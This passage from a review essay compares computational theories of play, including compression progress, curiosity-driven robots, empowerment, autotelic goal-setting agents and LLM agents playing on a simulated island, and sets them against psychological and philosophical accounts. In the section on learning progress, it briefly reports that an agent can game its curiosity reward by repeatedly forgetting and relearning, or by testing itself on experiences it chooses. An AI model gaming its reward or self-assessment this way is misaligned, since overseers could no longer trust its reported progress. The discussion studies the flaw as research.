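where C is the number of bits that the agent needs to record its history with the help of that model. Suppose a child watches a lamp flash red and green a hundred times. If she sees no pattern, she needs one bit for each flash, or 100 bits. Once she notices that the colours alternate, a short rule of perhaps 20 bits replaces the whole list, and the discovery is worth 80 bits of fun. Watching the same lamp the next day is worth nothing.

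In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) uses this to separate beauty from interest. Something is beautiful to an observer to the extent that the observer can compress it, and interesting while the observer is getting better at compressing it. On the second day, the lamp is as simple as before but no longer interesting. An agent can also have fun without doing anything new, by finding a pattern in what it already remembers.

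The controller can learn to look for places where it will learn. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, every red box contains a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box contains noise. The agent learns that opening red boxes brings reward, so it opens the next one even though it has never seen the pattern inside. Schmidhuber prefers compression to information gain because simple statistics miss some regularities. A program that only tracks how often each digit occurs can't distinguish the digits of pi from random digits, yet a very short program can calculate all of them.

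The theory is about motive, since it identifies what the player enjoys. It also suggests a function, because an infant who knows the effects of its actions can later get food or warmth more easily. Schmidhuber applies the theory to mathematicians, composers, dancers and comedians as well as infants. This breadth makes it hard to test, because one can describe almost anything enjoyable, after the event, as the discovery of some pattern. A test would have to measure learning and enjoyment separately.

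### Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity

An agent can't re-examine all its past experience every time it acts, so a working robot needs a shortcut. Oudeyer and colleagues designed one called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity. They had infant play in mind, and noted that babies often prefer keys, magazines or flowers to the toys that adults choose for them. Their robot sorts its experience into regions of similar situations and compares its errors only within a region.

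1. The robot stores each experience, which consists of what its sensors registered, what it did and what its sensors registered next. At first, all experiences belong to a single region.
2. When a region contains too many experiences (more than 50 in the 2004 version), the robot splits it in two. It picks one sensor or movement setting and a cut-off value, so that the outcomes on each side of the cut are as alike as possible.
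3. Each region has its own predictor. The simplest kind finds the most similar past experience in the region and predicts that the same thing will happen again.
4. After each action, the robot adds the squared prediction error to that region's list.
5. The region's learning progress is the average of its errors from a little earlier minus the average of its latest errors.
6. To choose what to do next, the robot considers a sample of possible actions, finds the region that each belongs to, and takes the action whose region shows the most progress. It sometimes acts at random instead, which lets it notice progress elsewhere.

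This solves the problem of the robot that opens and closes its eyes. When it closes them, it compares its error with the error from the last time they were closed, and finds no improvement.

Oudeyer and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated robot with two wheels and a toy that responded to sounds. Low sounds made the toy move at random, medium sounds made it stop, and high sounds made it jump to the robot. The robot had to predict its distance from the toy, which was easy after a high sound and impossible after a low one. After a medium sound, the distance depended on the speed of each wheel. The robot first made all kinds of sounds, then concentrated on high ones. Once it could predict their effects, it moved on to medium sounds, and it rarely made low ones. In 100 repetitions, it learned to predict the effects of medium sounds about 2.6 times as fast as a robot that acted at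 random.

### The Playground Experiment

Oudeyer and colleagues then put a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could bash. The robot could not walk, but it could turn its head, crouch and bite, or swing a leg. Five numbers controlled the direction, depth and strength of these movements. Its sensors detected only whether an object was visible, whether something was in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. The robot started with no information linking these events to its movements.

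In a typical run, the robot began by acting at random, then spent a while only looking around. Next it bit at the air in all directions, and after that it bashed without looking at anything in particular. It then went back to looking, this time around one of the toys, as though studying how the toy went in and out of view. Then it repeatedly bit the toy that it could bite, and finally it looked at the other toy and bashed it. The program did not reward successful bites or bashes.

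Each run took nearly a day, so Oudeyer and colleagues recorded several thousand actions, built a simulation from them and ran it 200 times. Every run included a period of frequent successful biting, and 78 per cent included a period of frequent successful bashing. In 34 per cent of runs, the robot followed the whole sequence, from looking to unsuccessful attempts to successful ones. Biting usually came before bashing, which has more settings to learn, but some runs reversed the order. Oudeyer and colleagues compare this to infants, most of whom sit before they crawl, though a few crawl first.

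A "progress niche" is a situation in which a learner is currently improving. It depends on the learner's body and history as well as on the toy, and it disappears as the learner masters the toy. This explains how an activity can be fascinating for a week and then dull, without the designer having to schedule the change.

The robot's behaviour fits much of the definition of play. It repeated its actions with variation, had no task, and moved on of its own accord. But the designers chose three movements and three sensors that suited the two toys, so they had already decided most of what could become interesting. They also let the toys come to rest before each new action. This made the effects of an action learnable in a reasonable time, but it also meant that no action had a lasting effect, so the robot could not have built a tower, for example. Oudeyer and colleagues say that the system is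 not a model of human development, and that learning progress is unlikely to be a child's only motive.

### Later robots at free play

In *Learning to Play with Intrinsically-Motivated Self-Aware Agents* (2018), Haber, Mrowca and colleagues put a simulated agent in a virtual room with objects that it could see and move. One network learned to predict the effects of the agent's actions, and another learned to predict the first network's errors. The agent chose actions for which the second network predicted large errors. It first learned how its own movements changed its view, then began to approach objects and gather them together. Rewarding a form of prediction error probably worked here because the room contained little that the agent couldn't learn.

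Children's free play also produces rows, towers and patterns, and an agent that only seeks information has no particular reason to make these. In *Regularity as Intrinsic Reward for Free Play* (2023), Sancaktar and colleagues added a reward for regular arrangements. The agent compares the positions of every pair of objects, and the reward is higher when the same differences recur. Three blocks in an evenly spaced row score higher than three scattered blocks because the gap between the first and second matches the gap between the second and third.

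Sancaktar and colleagues combined this reward for regularity with a reward for disagreement. The agent trained several models of how objects affect one another, and planned actions whose results the models predicted differently. Disagreement is a practical stand-in for information gain, because models that have seen enough noise should all settle on the same average prediction. With both rewards, the agent built a variety of regular structures and did better at later assembly tasks without further training on them. But the reward for regularity does not fade with learning, so the hundredth row of blocks earns as much reward as the first. This suits a child who lines up her toy cars every morning, but it fits Schmidhuber's theory less well, because he rewards only regularities that the agent has yet to learn.

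In *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Oudeyer (2018) illustrates how play prepares a child for later tasks with the example of a baby who wants a box of sweets on top of a kitchen cupboard. If the baby tries only to get closer to the sweets, it will crawl to the foot of the cupboard and stretch out an arm in vain. It would do better to forget the sweets and play, because months later, once it has learned to walk, climb and push a chair, it can come back and reach them.

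Oudeyer describes a robot in a similar position. An engineer might want it to move a ball that is out of reach, but random movements would rarely move it. Instead, the robot practised whatever it was improving at. Playing with its own hand led it to a joystick, which moved a toy crane that could push the ball. The robot discovered all of this within a few hours. So play can be useful for a task because the player ignores the task, though this also depends on a world in which easy skills happen to lead to harder ones.

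### When there is nothing left to learn

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, prove that learning progress must run out in a fixed world. They measure it on a fixed set of test questions that the agent can't choose or study. If E₀ is the agent's error at the start and E_T is its error after T steps, the rewards add up to

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T = E₀ − E_T

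because each intermediate error appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the robot with the ball started at 0.50 and can never get below 0.10, the ball can pay it 0.40 in total, of which it has already had 0.20. Even noise can pay a little, while the agent is finding out that it is noise.

The proof also indicates how measured progress can be misleading. If the agent is rewarded for gains but not penalized for losses, it can keep collecting reward by repeatedly forgetting and relearning the same thing. If it tests itself on experiences it chooses, it may seem to improve a great deal while learning little. In one of Mittal and Gupta's experiments, testing this way exaggerated the agent's progress by a factor of about 40.

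They also let a program divide its practice among 24 kinds of learnable grid puzzle and eight kinds of pure noise. The program spent half its time on the noise when rewarded for prediction error, but only 22 per cent when rewarded for learning progress. Its final accuracy was 38.7 per cent with learning progress, 33.8 per cent with prediction error, and 37.6 per cent when it had no curiosity reward and chose its practice at random. Learning progress therefore kept the program from spending too much time on noise, but made it only slightly more accurate than random practice did.

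If fun is learning progress, a child can get only a limited amount of fun from any toy that works in a fixed way. A defender of the theory can reply that a child on a slide for the twentieth time is still refining her balance. That may be true, but somebody would need to show that she is improving and that she stops sliding once she no longer improves.

Keller and colleagues studied activity that continues without any such improvement. In earlier experiments, researchers held the heads of young zebrafish still and showed them a moving pattern that made them seem to drift backwards. Swimming had no effect on the view. The fish reliably repeated a cycle of struggling, giving up for a while and trying again. When Keller and colleagues trained a simulated fish with rewards based on prediction error, random network distillation, disagreement or learning progress, it eventually settled into either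 constant swimming or constant rest. They attribute this to rewards that fade as the fish gets used to what it is doing.

Their own reward uses two models of the world. The simulated fish learns one in open water, where swimming works normally, and this model then stays fixed. It learns the other in its present surroundings. The mismatch ε is the difference between their predictions, and the reward is

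r = |ε̂ − ε|

where ε̂ is a running average of past mismatches. The mismatch is high when the fish swims, because the old model predicts movement, and low when it rests. The fish earns a reward for a change in either direction, so it alternates. The old model never changes, so the reward doesn't wear out. The simulated fish switched between swimming and rest much as real fish do. Its network also reproduced nearly all the variation in recorded brain activity that a model could be expected to explain, including the activity of glial cells called astrocytes.

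A fish with its head held still is not playing, and Keller and colleagues helped the simulated fish by rewarding it in earlier training for resting once it had regained its position, and by discouraging effort with a further penalty. Even so, the experiment is evidence that learning progress does not fully explain what animals do without an external reward. It also suggests that an activity can stay attractive because the animal keeps comparing the present with what is normal.

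### Where learning and control pull apart

A light switch gives a robot one bit of control for as long as it works, but the robot soon has nothing left to learn from it. The robot can learn from traffic outside a window but can't influence it. An agent that seeks control may therefore stay with the switch indefinitely, which *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* calls "camping on a toy".

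*From Curiosity to Competence* compares the pursuits of learning and empowerment on a grid with ordinary floor, slippery ice and deadly lava. The first agent knew its position and the direction it was facing, and had 10,000 steps to explore. When the reward was information gain, it discovered the most places, but it kept trying to predict how it would slide on the ice and often slid into the lava. When the reward was empowerment, it stayed where it started and never died. When the reward was the sum of the two, it explored most of the grid and avoided the ice once it had learned that it could not control its movements there.

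A second agent, which had to learn its own state description from images, showed the same pattern more weakly, with some differences. Its description of a scene kept changing slightly as it learned, so familiar places still registered as novel, and rewarding novelty led to very little exploration. Rewarding empowerment made the agent cautious in a predictable world, where it kept well away from walls and lava. When obstacles moved at random, the same reward kept it moving, because standing still no longer preserved its options.

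An agent with the combined reward resembles a sensible child, who explores a new playground but stays off the ice once she has fallen. Combining the rewards does not show that control and learning are a single motive, because the first agent behaved quite differently under each reward alone. Adding them also weights one bit of control and one bit of knowledge equally, and neither theory gives a reason for doing so.

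## Third view: play is setting and pursuing one's own goals

An agent can pursue control or learning without a particular goal in mind, but children at play often have one. A child sitting on her bed might decide to throw every soft toy she owns into the laundry basket, and care about little else until she has done it. Nobody needs the toys in the basket. On the third view, this is play because she has set herself a goal and is trying to reach it.

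### From autotelic experiences to autotelic agents

The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi called experiences like hers autotelic, from the Greek words for self and goal. People do an autotelic activity for its own sake and an exotelic one for a reward. According to the University of Chicago Magazine, Csikszentmihalyi and his students studied chess, rock climbing, dancing to rock music, and surgery because he hoped to learn from play how to make work more enjoyable.

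The same activity can be autotelic or not depending on why someone does it, as with homework done out of interest or for a grade. *Experiencing the Autotelic* (2022) quotes a passage in which playing the stock market is autotelic when done to prove one's skill at forecasting, but not when done for money.

Csikszentmihalyi later became famous for his work on flow, the state of being absorbed in an activity that matches one's abilities. In *The Conditions of Flow*, he describes Alex, a tennis player who is bored with batting the ball over the net. Alex can get back into flow by setting himself a harder goal, such as beating a slightly better opponent. In *The Architecture of Flow*, the AI researcher Luc Steels contrasts the brief thrill of a roller coaster with the more lasting motive that keeps a learner looking for new challenges.

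Reinforcement learning researchers adopted the word "autotelic" but changed its meaning. Csikszentmihalyi used it for an activity that is its own goal. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, use it for agents that are intrinsically motivated to "represent, generate, pursue and master their own goals". Somebody who decides to learn touch-typing to get a better job has set her own goal, but she isn't typing for its own sake. A chess player may love the game for its own sake even though other people decided what counts as winning.

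### How an autotelic agent works

Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair:

g = (z_g, R_g)

Here z_g is a compact description of what the agent is aiming at, and R_g is a function that scores how well the agent has done. If a robot arm wants a red block in the corner of a table, z_g could be the coordinates of the corner, and the reward could be

R_g(s) = 1 if D(φ(s), z_g) < ε, and 0 otherwise

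where φ(s) picks out the block's position from the state s, D is the distance between that position and the corner, and ε is how near is near enough. The agent's policy takes the goal into account as well as the state, so the arm will move differently in the same situation if it wants the block somewhere else.

The agent then repeats the following loop.

1. It observes the situation it is in.
2. It picks a goal from those it can represent.
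3. It acts according to its policy for that goal and stores what happens.
4. It scores the stored experience with the goal's reward function. It can also score the same experience as an attempt at other goals. If the block was meant for the left corner but ended up in the right one, the agent has learned something about reaching the right corner.
5. It updates its policy. More advanced agents also update their goal descriptions, their reward functions and their rule for picking goals.

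In most of the systems that Colas and colleagues review, an engineer supplies the possible goals and the reward functions, so the agent's goals are its own only in the sense that it chooses among them. The reviewers still call such an agent autotelic, though less advanced.

Some agents learn what goals are possible from the states they have already encountered, so they can only aim for similar states. A program called IMAGINE avoids this limit by describing its goals in words and recombining the words. If it has grown a red plant and picked up a blue object, for example, it can set out to grow something blue, even if it has never seen that happen.

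The state description restricts goals as well as rewards. A reward function that depends only on a single state cannot distinguish two jumps from one, because the agent's state is the same after each. The designer has to add memory to the state or the reward function. This matters for modelling play because many games depend on how the player reached the final position.

### Picking the next goal

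Learning progress returns at the second step of the loop. An agent that picks goals at random wastes time on goals that are trivial or impossible. It could instead prefer goals of medium difficulty, which it reaches about half the time, but noise can mislead it. If it tosses a coin with the goal of getting heads, it will succeed half the time however long it practises. The usual remedy is to favour goals on which its success rate is changing:

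progress(g) = |C_now(g) − C_then(g)|

Here C_now(g) is the agent's current chance of reaching the goal, and C_then(g) is its chance some time ago. If its success rate at stacking three blocks has risen from 30 to 55 per cent, its progress is 0.25. Its progress with the coin is zero. The formula takes the absolute value of the change so that the agent also returns to goals it has begun to forget.

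This is progress in skill, whereas the robot dog on the play mat rewarded itself for progress in prediction. The two can differ, since the girl on the bed may know exactly where a toy will land when she throws it badly and still need a lot of practice. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) suggests a further refinement, measuring how well the agent does after it has had a chance to adapt to the task instead of straight away.

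Self-set goals also have a close connection to empowerment. Let Z be the goal an agent picks and S the states it then experiences. Colas and colleagues point out that the mutual information between them is

I(Z; S) = H(Z) − H(Z | S)

The mutual information between the goal an agent picks and the result it produces is high if the agent picks a wide variety of goals and an observer could work out from the result which one it had picked. An agent that picks equally often among eight goals and always reaches them scores three bits. If it ends up with the same heap of blocks whatever it tries to build, it scores zero. So an agent that learns to reach many different goals also gains control over its surroundings. Unlike an agent that merely prefers to have options, it has to commit to one goal at a time and try to reach it.

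### Human games as programs

People's goals are often much stranger than getting a block into a corner. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) mention Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every space of a supermarket car park. To study such goals, they showed people a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and asked them to invent a single-player game with a way of keeping score. They collected 98 games and translated each by hand into a short program that reads a record of what the player did and returns a score.

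Every program has a part that describes how to play and a part that awards points. It can also include instructions for setting up the room and a condition that ends the game. One goal was to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk. A program can express this goal because it can track events in order and check that the player stays on the rug until the block lands.

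The inventors relied on common sense about objects. They mostly threw balls and stacked blocks. A few threw blocks, but nobody tried to stack balls. They also reused a small set of parts. Of the 126 kinds of expression in the programs, five accounted for almost half of all uses, and 63 appeared only once.

Davidson and colleagues then built a generator of new games. It scores a game on 89 features, such as its length, whether any condition is redundant, and whether its parts are related. It learned how much weight to give each feature by comparing the human games with randomly corrupted versions. It then altered and recombined games, keeping the best example of each type.

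A hundred other people rated the results without knowing where they came from. When a generated game was of a type that some participant had also invented, the raters found it as fun and as human-like as the real games, with no significant difference on any of seven qualities. They found the other generated games, whose types no participant had invented, harder to understand and less fun to play than real games. Some of these combined sensible parts that didn't belong together, such as throwing a golf ball and arranging blocks. Games that the generator scored higher also tended to get higher ratings for fun.

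This is good evidence that one can write playful goals as reward functions, including awkward conditions such as staying on the rug. It is weaker evidence about why people want to reach those goals. The generator's score measures how closely a game resembles the games people invent, not how much control or learning it offers the player. The participants also invented their games because a researcher asked them to.

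### Language models that pick their own goals

Language makes it easy to describe a huge number of goals, but an agent can't keep testing itself on all of them to find out where it is improving. In *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025), a small language model estimated its own progress instead. The model acted in Little-Zoo, a text-only world where it could pick things up, grow plants, use plants to raise herbivores, and use herbivores to raise carnivores. Of the 25,000 goals, 80 per cent were impossible, such as raising a lion in a scene without water for the plants. Only about 25 goals involved carnivores.

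A second copy of the language model read each goal and predicted the agent's chance of success. Because this copy learned to represent similar goals in similar ways, practice at one goal also changed its predictions for related ones. The agent compared these predictions with those from an earlier version of the copy and picked each goal with probability proportional to the difference. At first it picked all its goals at random, and by the end it still did so a fifth of the time.

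After 500,000 attempts, the agent could reach at least 90 per cent of the test goals in every category. An agent that tracked its progress on each goal separately never mastered the carnivore goals. A third agent learned faster than either, but only because the researchers had told it which goals belonged together and which were impossible. Gaven and colleagues warn against generalising from a small model in such a controlled world. They also wrote all the goals themselves, so the agent chose which goals to practise but did not invent any.

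Later goals in a world like this are chains of earlier ones, and longer chains take an agent longer to master, so progress eventually stalls. *HERAKLES* (2025) presents a language-model agent that turns goals it has mastered into low-level skills, so that it can treat raising a plant as one step toward a harder goal.

Large language models can also propose goals without any measure of progress. The agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) follows an instruction to set itself a task and then tries to do it. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes agents that had neither a task nor an instruction to set one. Each settled into building projects, investigating itself, or developing philosophical ideas, and only building projects sounds much like play.

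### Thirteen agents on an island

Cloos and colleagues' agents spent thirty hours on a simulated island, where each had a body and objects to handle. They received the position, size and colour of every object as text, and could move, stop, jump, and pick up, place and throw objects. Every hour, the system cleared the language model's working memory and reset the island. It kept only the agent's files, mainly a diary of events and notes on what the agent had learned.

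Cloos and colleagues found four signatures of play in the records. The agents made up their own rules and challenges, such as hopping round a ring of cubes without touching the ground. They also returned to old activities with variations. One agent drew a different figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive hours, checking its list of earlier figures to avoid repeats. The agents also played make-believe. One that had arranged twelve cubes as a clock face noticed that it was really four o'clock and went to stand where the hour hand should be. Another lost its ring in the sea and built a heart of stones in memory of it.

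Finally, the agents seemed to pursue goals for their own sake, and they were willing to change them. One seemed delighted to have juggled two cubes for fifty rounds. It then noticed that the fifty rounds had taken 2.4 seconds, although a cube needs about 2.6 seconds to come down from a single throw. It had been grabbing the cubes again right after releasing them, so it cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

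To compare models, Cloos and colleagues had another language model identify episodes of play in the transcripts and score them. They told it to count only actions on the island, because an agent can easily write that it is having fun. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high on each signature as agents built on Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The scores still depend on one language model's reading of what the agents wrote and did.

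The thirty hours taught the agents a good deal, as four later tasks showed. Each agent had one hour for each task.

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | New to the island |
|---|---|---|
| Build towers of five blocks | 8 of 13 agents built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
| Carry objects to the highest point | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block up there without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
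| Build the tallest tower | About the same | About the same |

Cloos and colleagues edited the agents' notes to test what they had learned. The island has only enough cubes for two towers of five, but throwing the rock hard enough creates more cubes. When the researchers deleted every mention of this trick from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two, and its results on the other tasks did not change. A different agent had discovered that throwing a block in mid-jump makes it fly much higher, which Cloos and colleagues had not known. Without its notes on this, the agent took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the highest point.

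The notes could also do harm. One agent wrote that placing cubes was an unreliable way to stack them and that throwing them was better. This was false, and the agent built taller towers after the researchers deleted the note. Another wrote that jumping was useless for climbing, and never reached a high platform in thirty hours.

The edits show that the skills were in the notes, at least in the three agents whose files Cloos and colleagues edited. This does not show that play was a particularly good way to acquire those skills, because the agents in the comparison group had no experience of the island at all. A fairer comparison would be with agents instructed to spend thirty hours systematically testing every object.

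### What prompts and human text explain

Perhaps the agents were just following instructions, since their file described them as curious and as loving to explore and learn new things. To test this, Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without the file and with a much shorter general prompt. These agents took up about as wide a range of activities as the others. But five agents built on GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6 had the file and did far less. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, and no Kimi agent recorded drawing anything on the ground. So the description seems neither necessary nor sufficient for the behaviour.

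But removing it did not remove all encouragement. The agents' note templates still included instructions to record techniques and to write down what would confirm or refute a hypothesis. Whenever an agent stopped, it received an automatic request to carry on doing whatever it wanted, whereas a healthy puppy doesn't need prompting to keep playing. Cloos and colleagues also found that without the hourly resets, agents became less active after a few hours and often got stuck in idle loops.

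The agents knew about basketball, bowling and the constellation Orion from training on human text, which explains much of what they did. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) discusses what the philosopher Margaret Boden calls combinational creativity, which joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Using a lost-and-found ring as a basketball hoop fits this description well.

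Learning from human text explains less about why an agent starts one of these activities and then leaves it for another. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 also learned from a lot of human writing, yet they spent their time differently. Learning from human text also doesn't guarantee humanlike choices. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports a controlled experiment that found this difference. The differences on the island must come from something in how the models are built or trained, but Cloos and colleagues do not identify it.

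### Are self-set goals pursued for their own sake?

A violinist who always practises whichever scale will improve her technique fastest chooses her own goals, but we would say she is practising rather than playing. An autotelic agent that picks goals by learning progress chooses in the same way. Colas and colleagues present such agents as a way to acquire a repertoire of skills. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu and Yuan, 2022) describes an agent that pursues harder and harder goals until it has mastered everything it can. If the agent pursues each goal for the competence it brings, the activity is not autotelic in Csikszentmihalyi's sense, because the goal is a means to something else.

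Research on intrinsic rewards often supports this reading. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) proposes that intrinsic motivation serves mainly to develop world models that help an agent adapt to new tasks. Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025) write in *Agent-centric learning* that an agent with intrinsic rewards, including rewards for reaching goals it sets itself, is still learning to maximise a number.

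A defender of the third view can reply that the rule for picking a goal need not be the motive for pursuing it. A man may take up tennis because his doctor told him to exercise, but during a rally he may want only to win the point. Similarly, learning progress affects which goal an autotelic agent picks, but once it has picked one, its reward depends on reaching that goal. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing the work between two agents. The upper agent learns which goals are informative and within reach, and the lower agent, after a period of unguided practice, learns how to reach the goals it is given.

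The reply also fits the distinction between function and motive. Colas and colleagues point out that people acquire skills without any specific future task in mind, even though evolution favoured this tendency because it helped their ancestors reproduce. A child could have inherited a rule that steers her towards goals she is getting better at, and still want only to get the toys into the basket.

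The rule a player uses to pick goals should still affect when the player stops. The man who plays on his doctor's advice may go home once he has had his exercise, even if he is enjoying the match. Learning progress runs out once the player has mastered a goal, so it does not explain why a girl still throws her toys into the basket every evening long after she has stopped missing. Alex's rule would explain this better, because he picks harder goals to keep tennis absorbing and could go on playing at the same level for as long as it absorbed him.

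The reward within the activity raises a separate difficulty. If it depends only on the final state, it is the same however that state came about. If the girl's father tips all the toys into the basket while she is out of the room, an agent with that reward would still receive it, but the girl will probably tip the toys out and start again.

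## Fourth view: these measures capture exploration and miss play

Sceptics of these measures accept that empowerment, novelty and learning progress are reasonable models of how an agent gets to know its surroundings, but they think play mostly begins after that. They see the girl who still throws her toys into the basket every evening, long after she has mastered the throw, as a typical player. They also think players often give up options and make easy things hard.

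### From exploring a toy to playing with it

The psychologist Corinne Hutt distinguished exploration from play in *Exploration and Play in Children* (1966, reprinted in Bruner, Jolly and Sylva's *Play*, 1976). She gave 30 nursery-school children, aged three to five, a red metal box with a lever on top. Moving the lever turned four counters, which Hutt could cover, and could also ring a bell in one direction and sound a buzzer in another. The children had six ten-minute sessions with the box in a room with five familiar toys.

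The children handled the box less and less when its sounds were switched off, but with the sounds on, they moved the lever more in each session until the fifth. Hutt counted the time they spent inspecting and feeling the box separately from everything else they did with it. Inspection fell steadily from the first session to the last while the other activities increased, so the rise in lever movements doesn't seem to reflect growing curiosity. The children's intent expressions relaxed, and they leaned on the lever to keep the bell ringing while they looked around the room, or ran about with a toy truck and rang the bell each time they passed.

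Hutt concluded that the child's question changes from "what does this object do?" to "what can I do with this object?" Children began to play only when they felt they knew the box, and they went back to investigating if they found a new feature during a game. They learned little while playing, and only by accident; one boy who started his game early never found the buzzer.

*Exploring a Novel Object by Preschool Children* reports the same sequence in later studies with Hutt's box. Wynberg, Boland and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Comprehensive View of Object-Oriented Play*, instead count exploring an object as one way of playing with it. Hutt also thought exploration and play were hard to separate in infants, because almost everything is new to them. Many of the robot models are based on infants, the age group in which the distinction is least clear.

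Hutt's distinction is a bigger problem for information gain and learning progress than for empowerment. The first two run out when the child has found out what the box does, which is just when she starts to play. Empowerment doesn't run out, and it roughly measures the answer to "what can I do with this object?" But the child with the truck has stopped surveying what she could do with the bell and is repeating the one thing she picked. Hutt quotes the anthropologist Margaret Mead's observation that for a child bouncing a ball, the deprivation is having to stop, not losing the ball. A measure that counts options would instead register the loss of the ball as the deprivation.

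Hutt's claim is about the motive of play, and children who are not trying to learn may still learn a good deal. In an experiment that Bruner and colleagues describe, children had to clamp two sticks together to reach a prize. Of those who had simply played with the sticks and clamps beforehand, 39 per cent solved the problem without help, compared with 41 per cent of those who had watched somebody do it and 8 per cent of those who had no preparation. Hutt and Reena Bhavnani also retested 48 children from Hutt's studies when they were between seven and ten. Boys who had once played inventively with a new toy averaged 76 on a test of original thinking, against 45 for boys who had investigated the toy and then done little else with it. For girls, the averages were 62 and 40. This follow-up is weaker evidence than the experiment with the sticks, because the inventive children may have been more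 original to begin with.

### Unnecessary obstacles

Hutt's children mostly made up their games around a single object. For games with established rules, the sceptics rely on philosophy. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Golf illustrates a fuller version of the definition, which Wikipedia's *Lusory attitude* quotes. The golfer wants a ball to be in a hole, and Suits calls this the prelusory goal because one can describe it without mentioning golf. Carrying the ball over and dropping it in would be most efficient, but the rules forbid this and require the golfer to hit the ball with a club from hundreds of yards away. The lusory attitude is the golfer's acceptance of these rules just because they make golf possible.

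Children accept such rules early. Bruner and colleagues mention a report by the psychologist Lev Vygotsky that young children would readily leave their favourite sweets uneaten if the sweets were "poison" in a game. The same rule would be a punishment outside the game.

An unnecessary obstacle does not by itself make an activity a game. Chu and Schulz (2023), in *Not Playing by the Rules*, point out that few children would walk twice as far to the school bus for the pleasure of it. They suggest that children may enjoy choosing the obstacles themselves, which fits Suits's requirement that the attempt be voluntary. Suits was also defining games, and much play is not a game in his sense. A child who leans on a lever to hear a bell accepts no obstacle, and neither does a bee that rolls a ball. So his definition identifies a large class of play that option counting handles poorly, but it can't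 replace the general definition.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), explains why anyone would want such obstacles. Usually we struggle in order to reach a goal, but in what Nguyen calls striving play, we adopt a goal in order to have the struggle. In the party game Twister, players contort themselves to keep their hands and feet on coloured spots. The funniest moment is when they all fall over, but the fall is only funny if they were really trying to stay up. A striving player therefore has to want to win while the game lasts, even though winning is not why she plays.

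This explains why the girl is annoyed when her father fills the basket for her. While she is throwing, she does want the toys in the basket, but she adopted that goal in order to throw. An agent rewarded only for the final state has the same temporary goal but lacks her reason for adopting it.

The historian Johan Huizinga objected more broadly in *Homo Ludens* (1938) that biologists and psychologists nearly always assumed that play must serve something other than play, and so never asked what the fun of it was. He described play as standing outside ordinary life and material interest, with its own boundaries of time and place. He still thought that individuals and cultures needed it. A chess game can train a player's memory even if she cares about nothing beyond the board, so play may have practical effects that the player isn't seeking.

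### Foolish goals

The developmental psychologists Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz have turned these ideas into a theory of how play helps people think. In 2020 they proposed that the play peculiar to humans, which appears after toddlerhood, consists of inventing problems. *The Red Spots Are Now Lava, We Shouldn’t Step on Them* summarises the theory as saying that players alter their usual costs and rewards, taking on costs they could avoid to pursue rewards they have made up. The problems may be arbitrary and the solutions poor, but the ideas can be useful beyond the problems that prompted them.

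In their 2023 paper, Chu and Schulz contrast this with laboratory research on curiosity, including their own. Children shake a closed box of marbles for longer when its contents are harder to guess, much as an agent rewarded for information gain would. Left alone with the box, they might never do this, and might instead roll the marbles across the table, arrange them in patterns, or put the box on top of them to make a car. The experiment shows that children investigate a question sensibly once they have it, but it can't show that they would have chosen that question.

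A defender of learning progress can reply that obstacles give the player something to learn. A child who can easily cross a room has to work out how to do it again when the carpet is lava. Chu and Schulz accept this sort of explanation for some play, such as when crows and monkeys balance on unstable branches, which may build their motor skills. They find it less convincing for a child who blows peas off a plate, or for adults who place stones on a grid to control territory in Go. They argue that the more elaborate a game is, the less its complexity seems to teach skills the player can use elsewhere. This is a good objection to the idea that play exists to teach general skills. It is a weaker objection to the idea that learning progress motivates play, because on that view a Go player finds improving at Go rewarding whether or not the skill is useful outside the game.

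Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2024), in *In praise of folly*, go further and argue that people often pursue goals remote from any use, "including information gain". They say such goals are valuable because even a foolish or unachievable goal contains information that helps a person think. Suppose a child decides to cross the dining room without touching the floor. She can now tell good ideas from bad ones. Cushions are relevant, curtains probably aren't, and the gap between two chairs matters because she has to jump it. A child who only wants to discover something new about the dining room has much less to guide her thinking. Schulz makes the same point with the board game Clue in a talk covered by MIT School of Science's *What's the point of play?*. Players know before they start that the solution must be a suspect, a weapon and a room, so the problem itself rules out nearly every other answer.

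Players also take their foolish goals seriously. Preschoolers who spill pretend tea mop it up where it spilled. Chu and Schulz call play "conditionally rational", meaning that the player acts efficiently given the goals and costs she has set herself. In *Goals, Play, and Cognitive Pragmatism*, Chu (2023) concludes more generally that people treat goals as valuable constraints on their reasoning.

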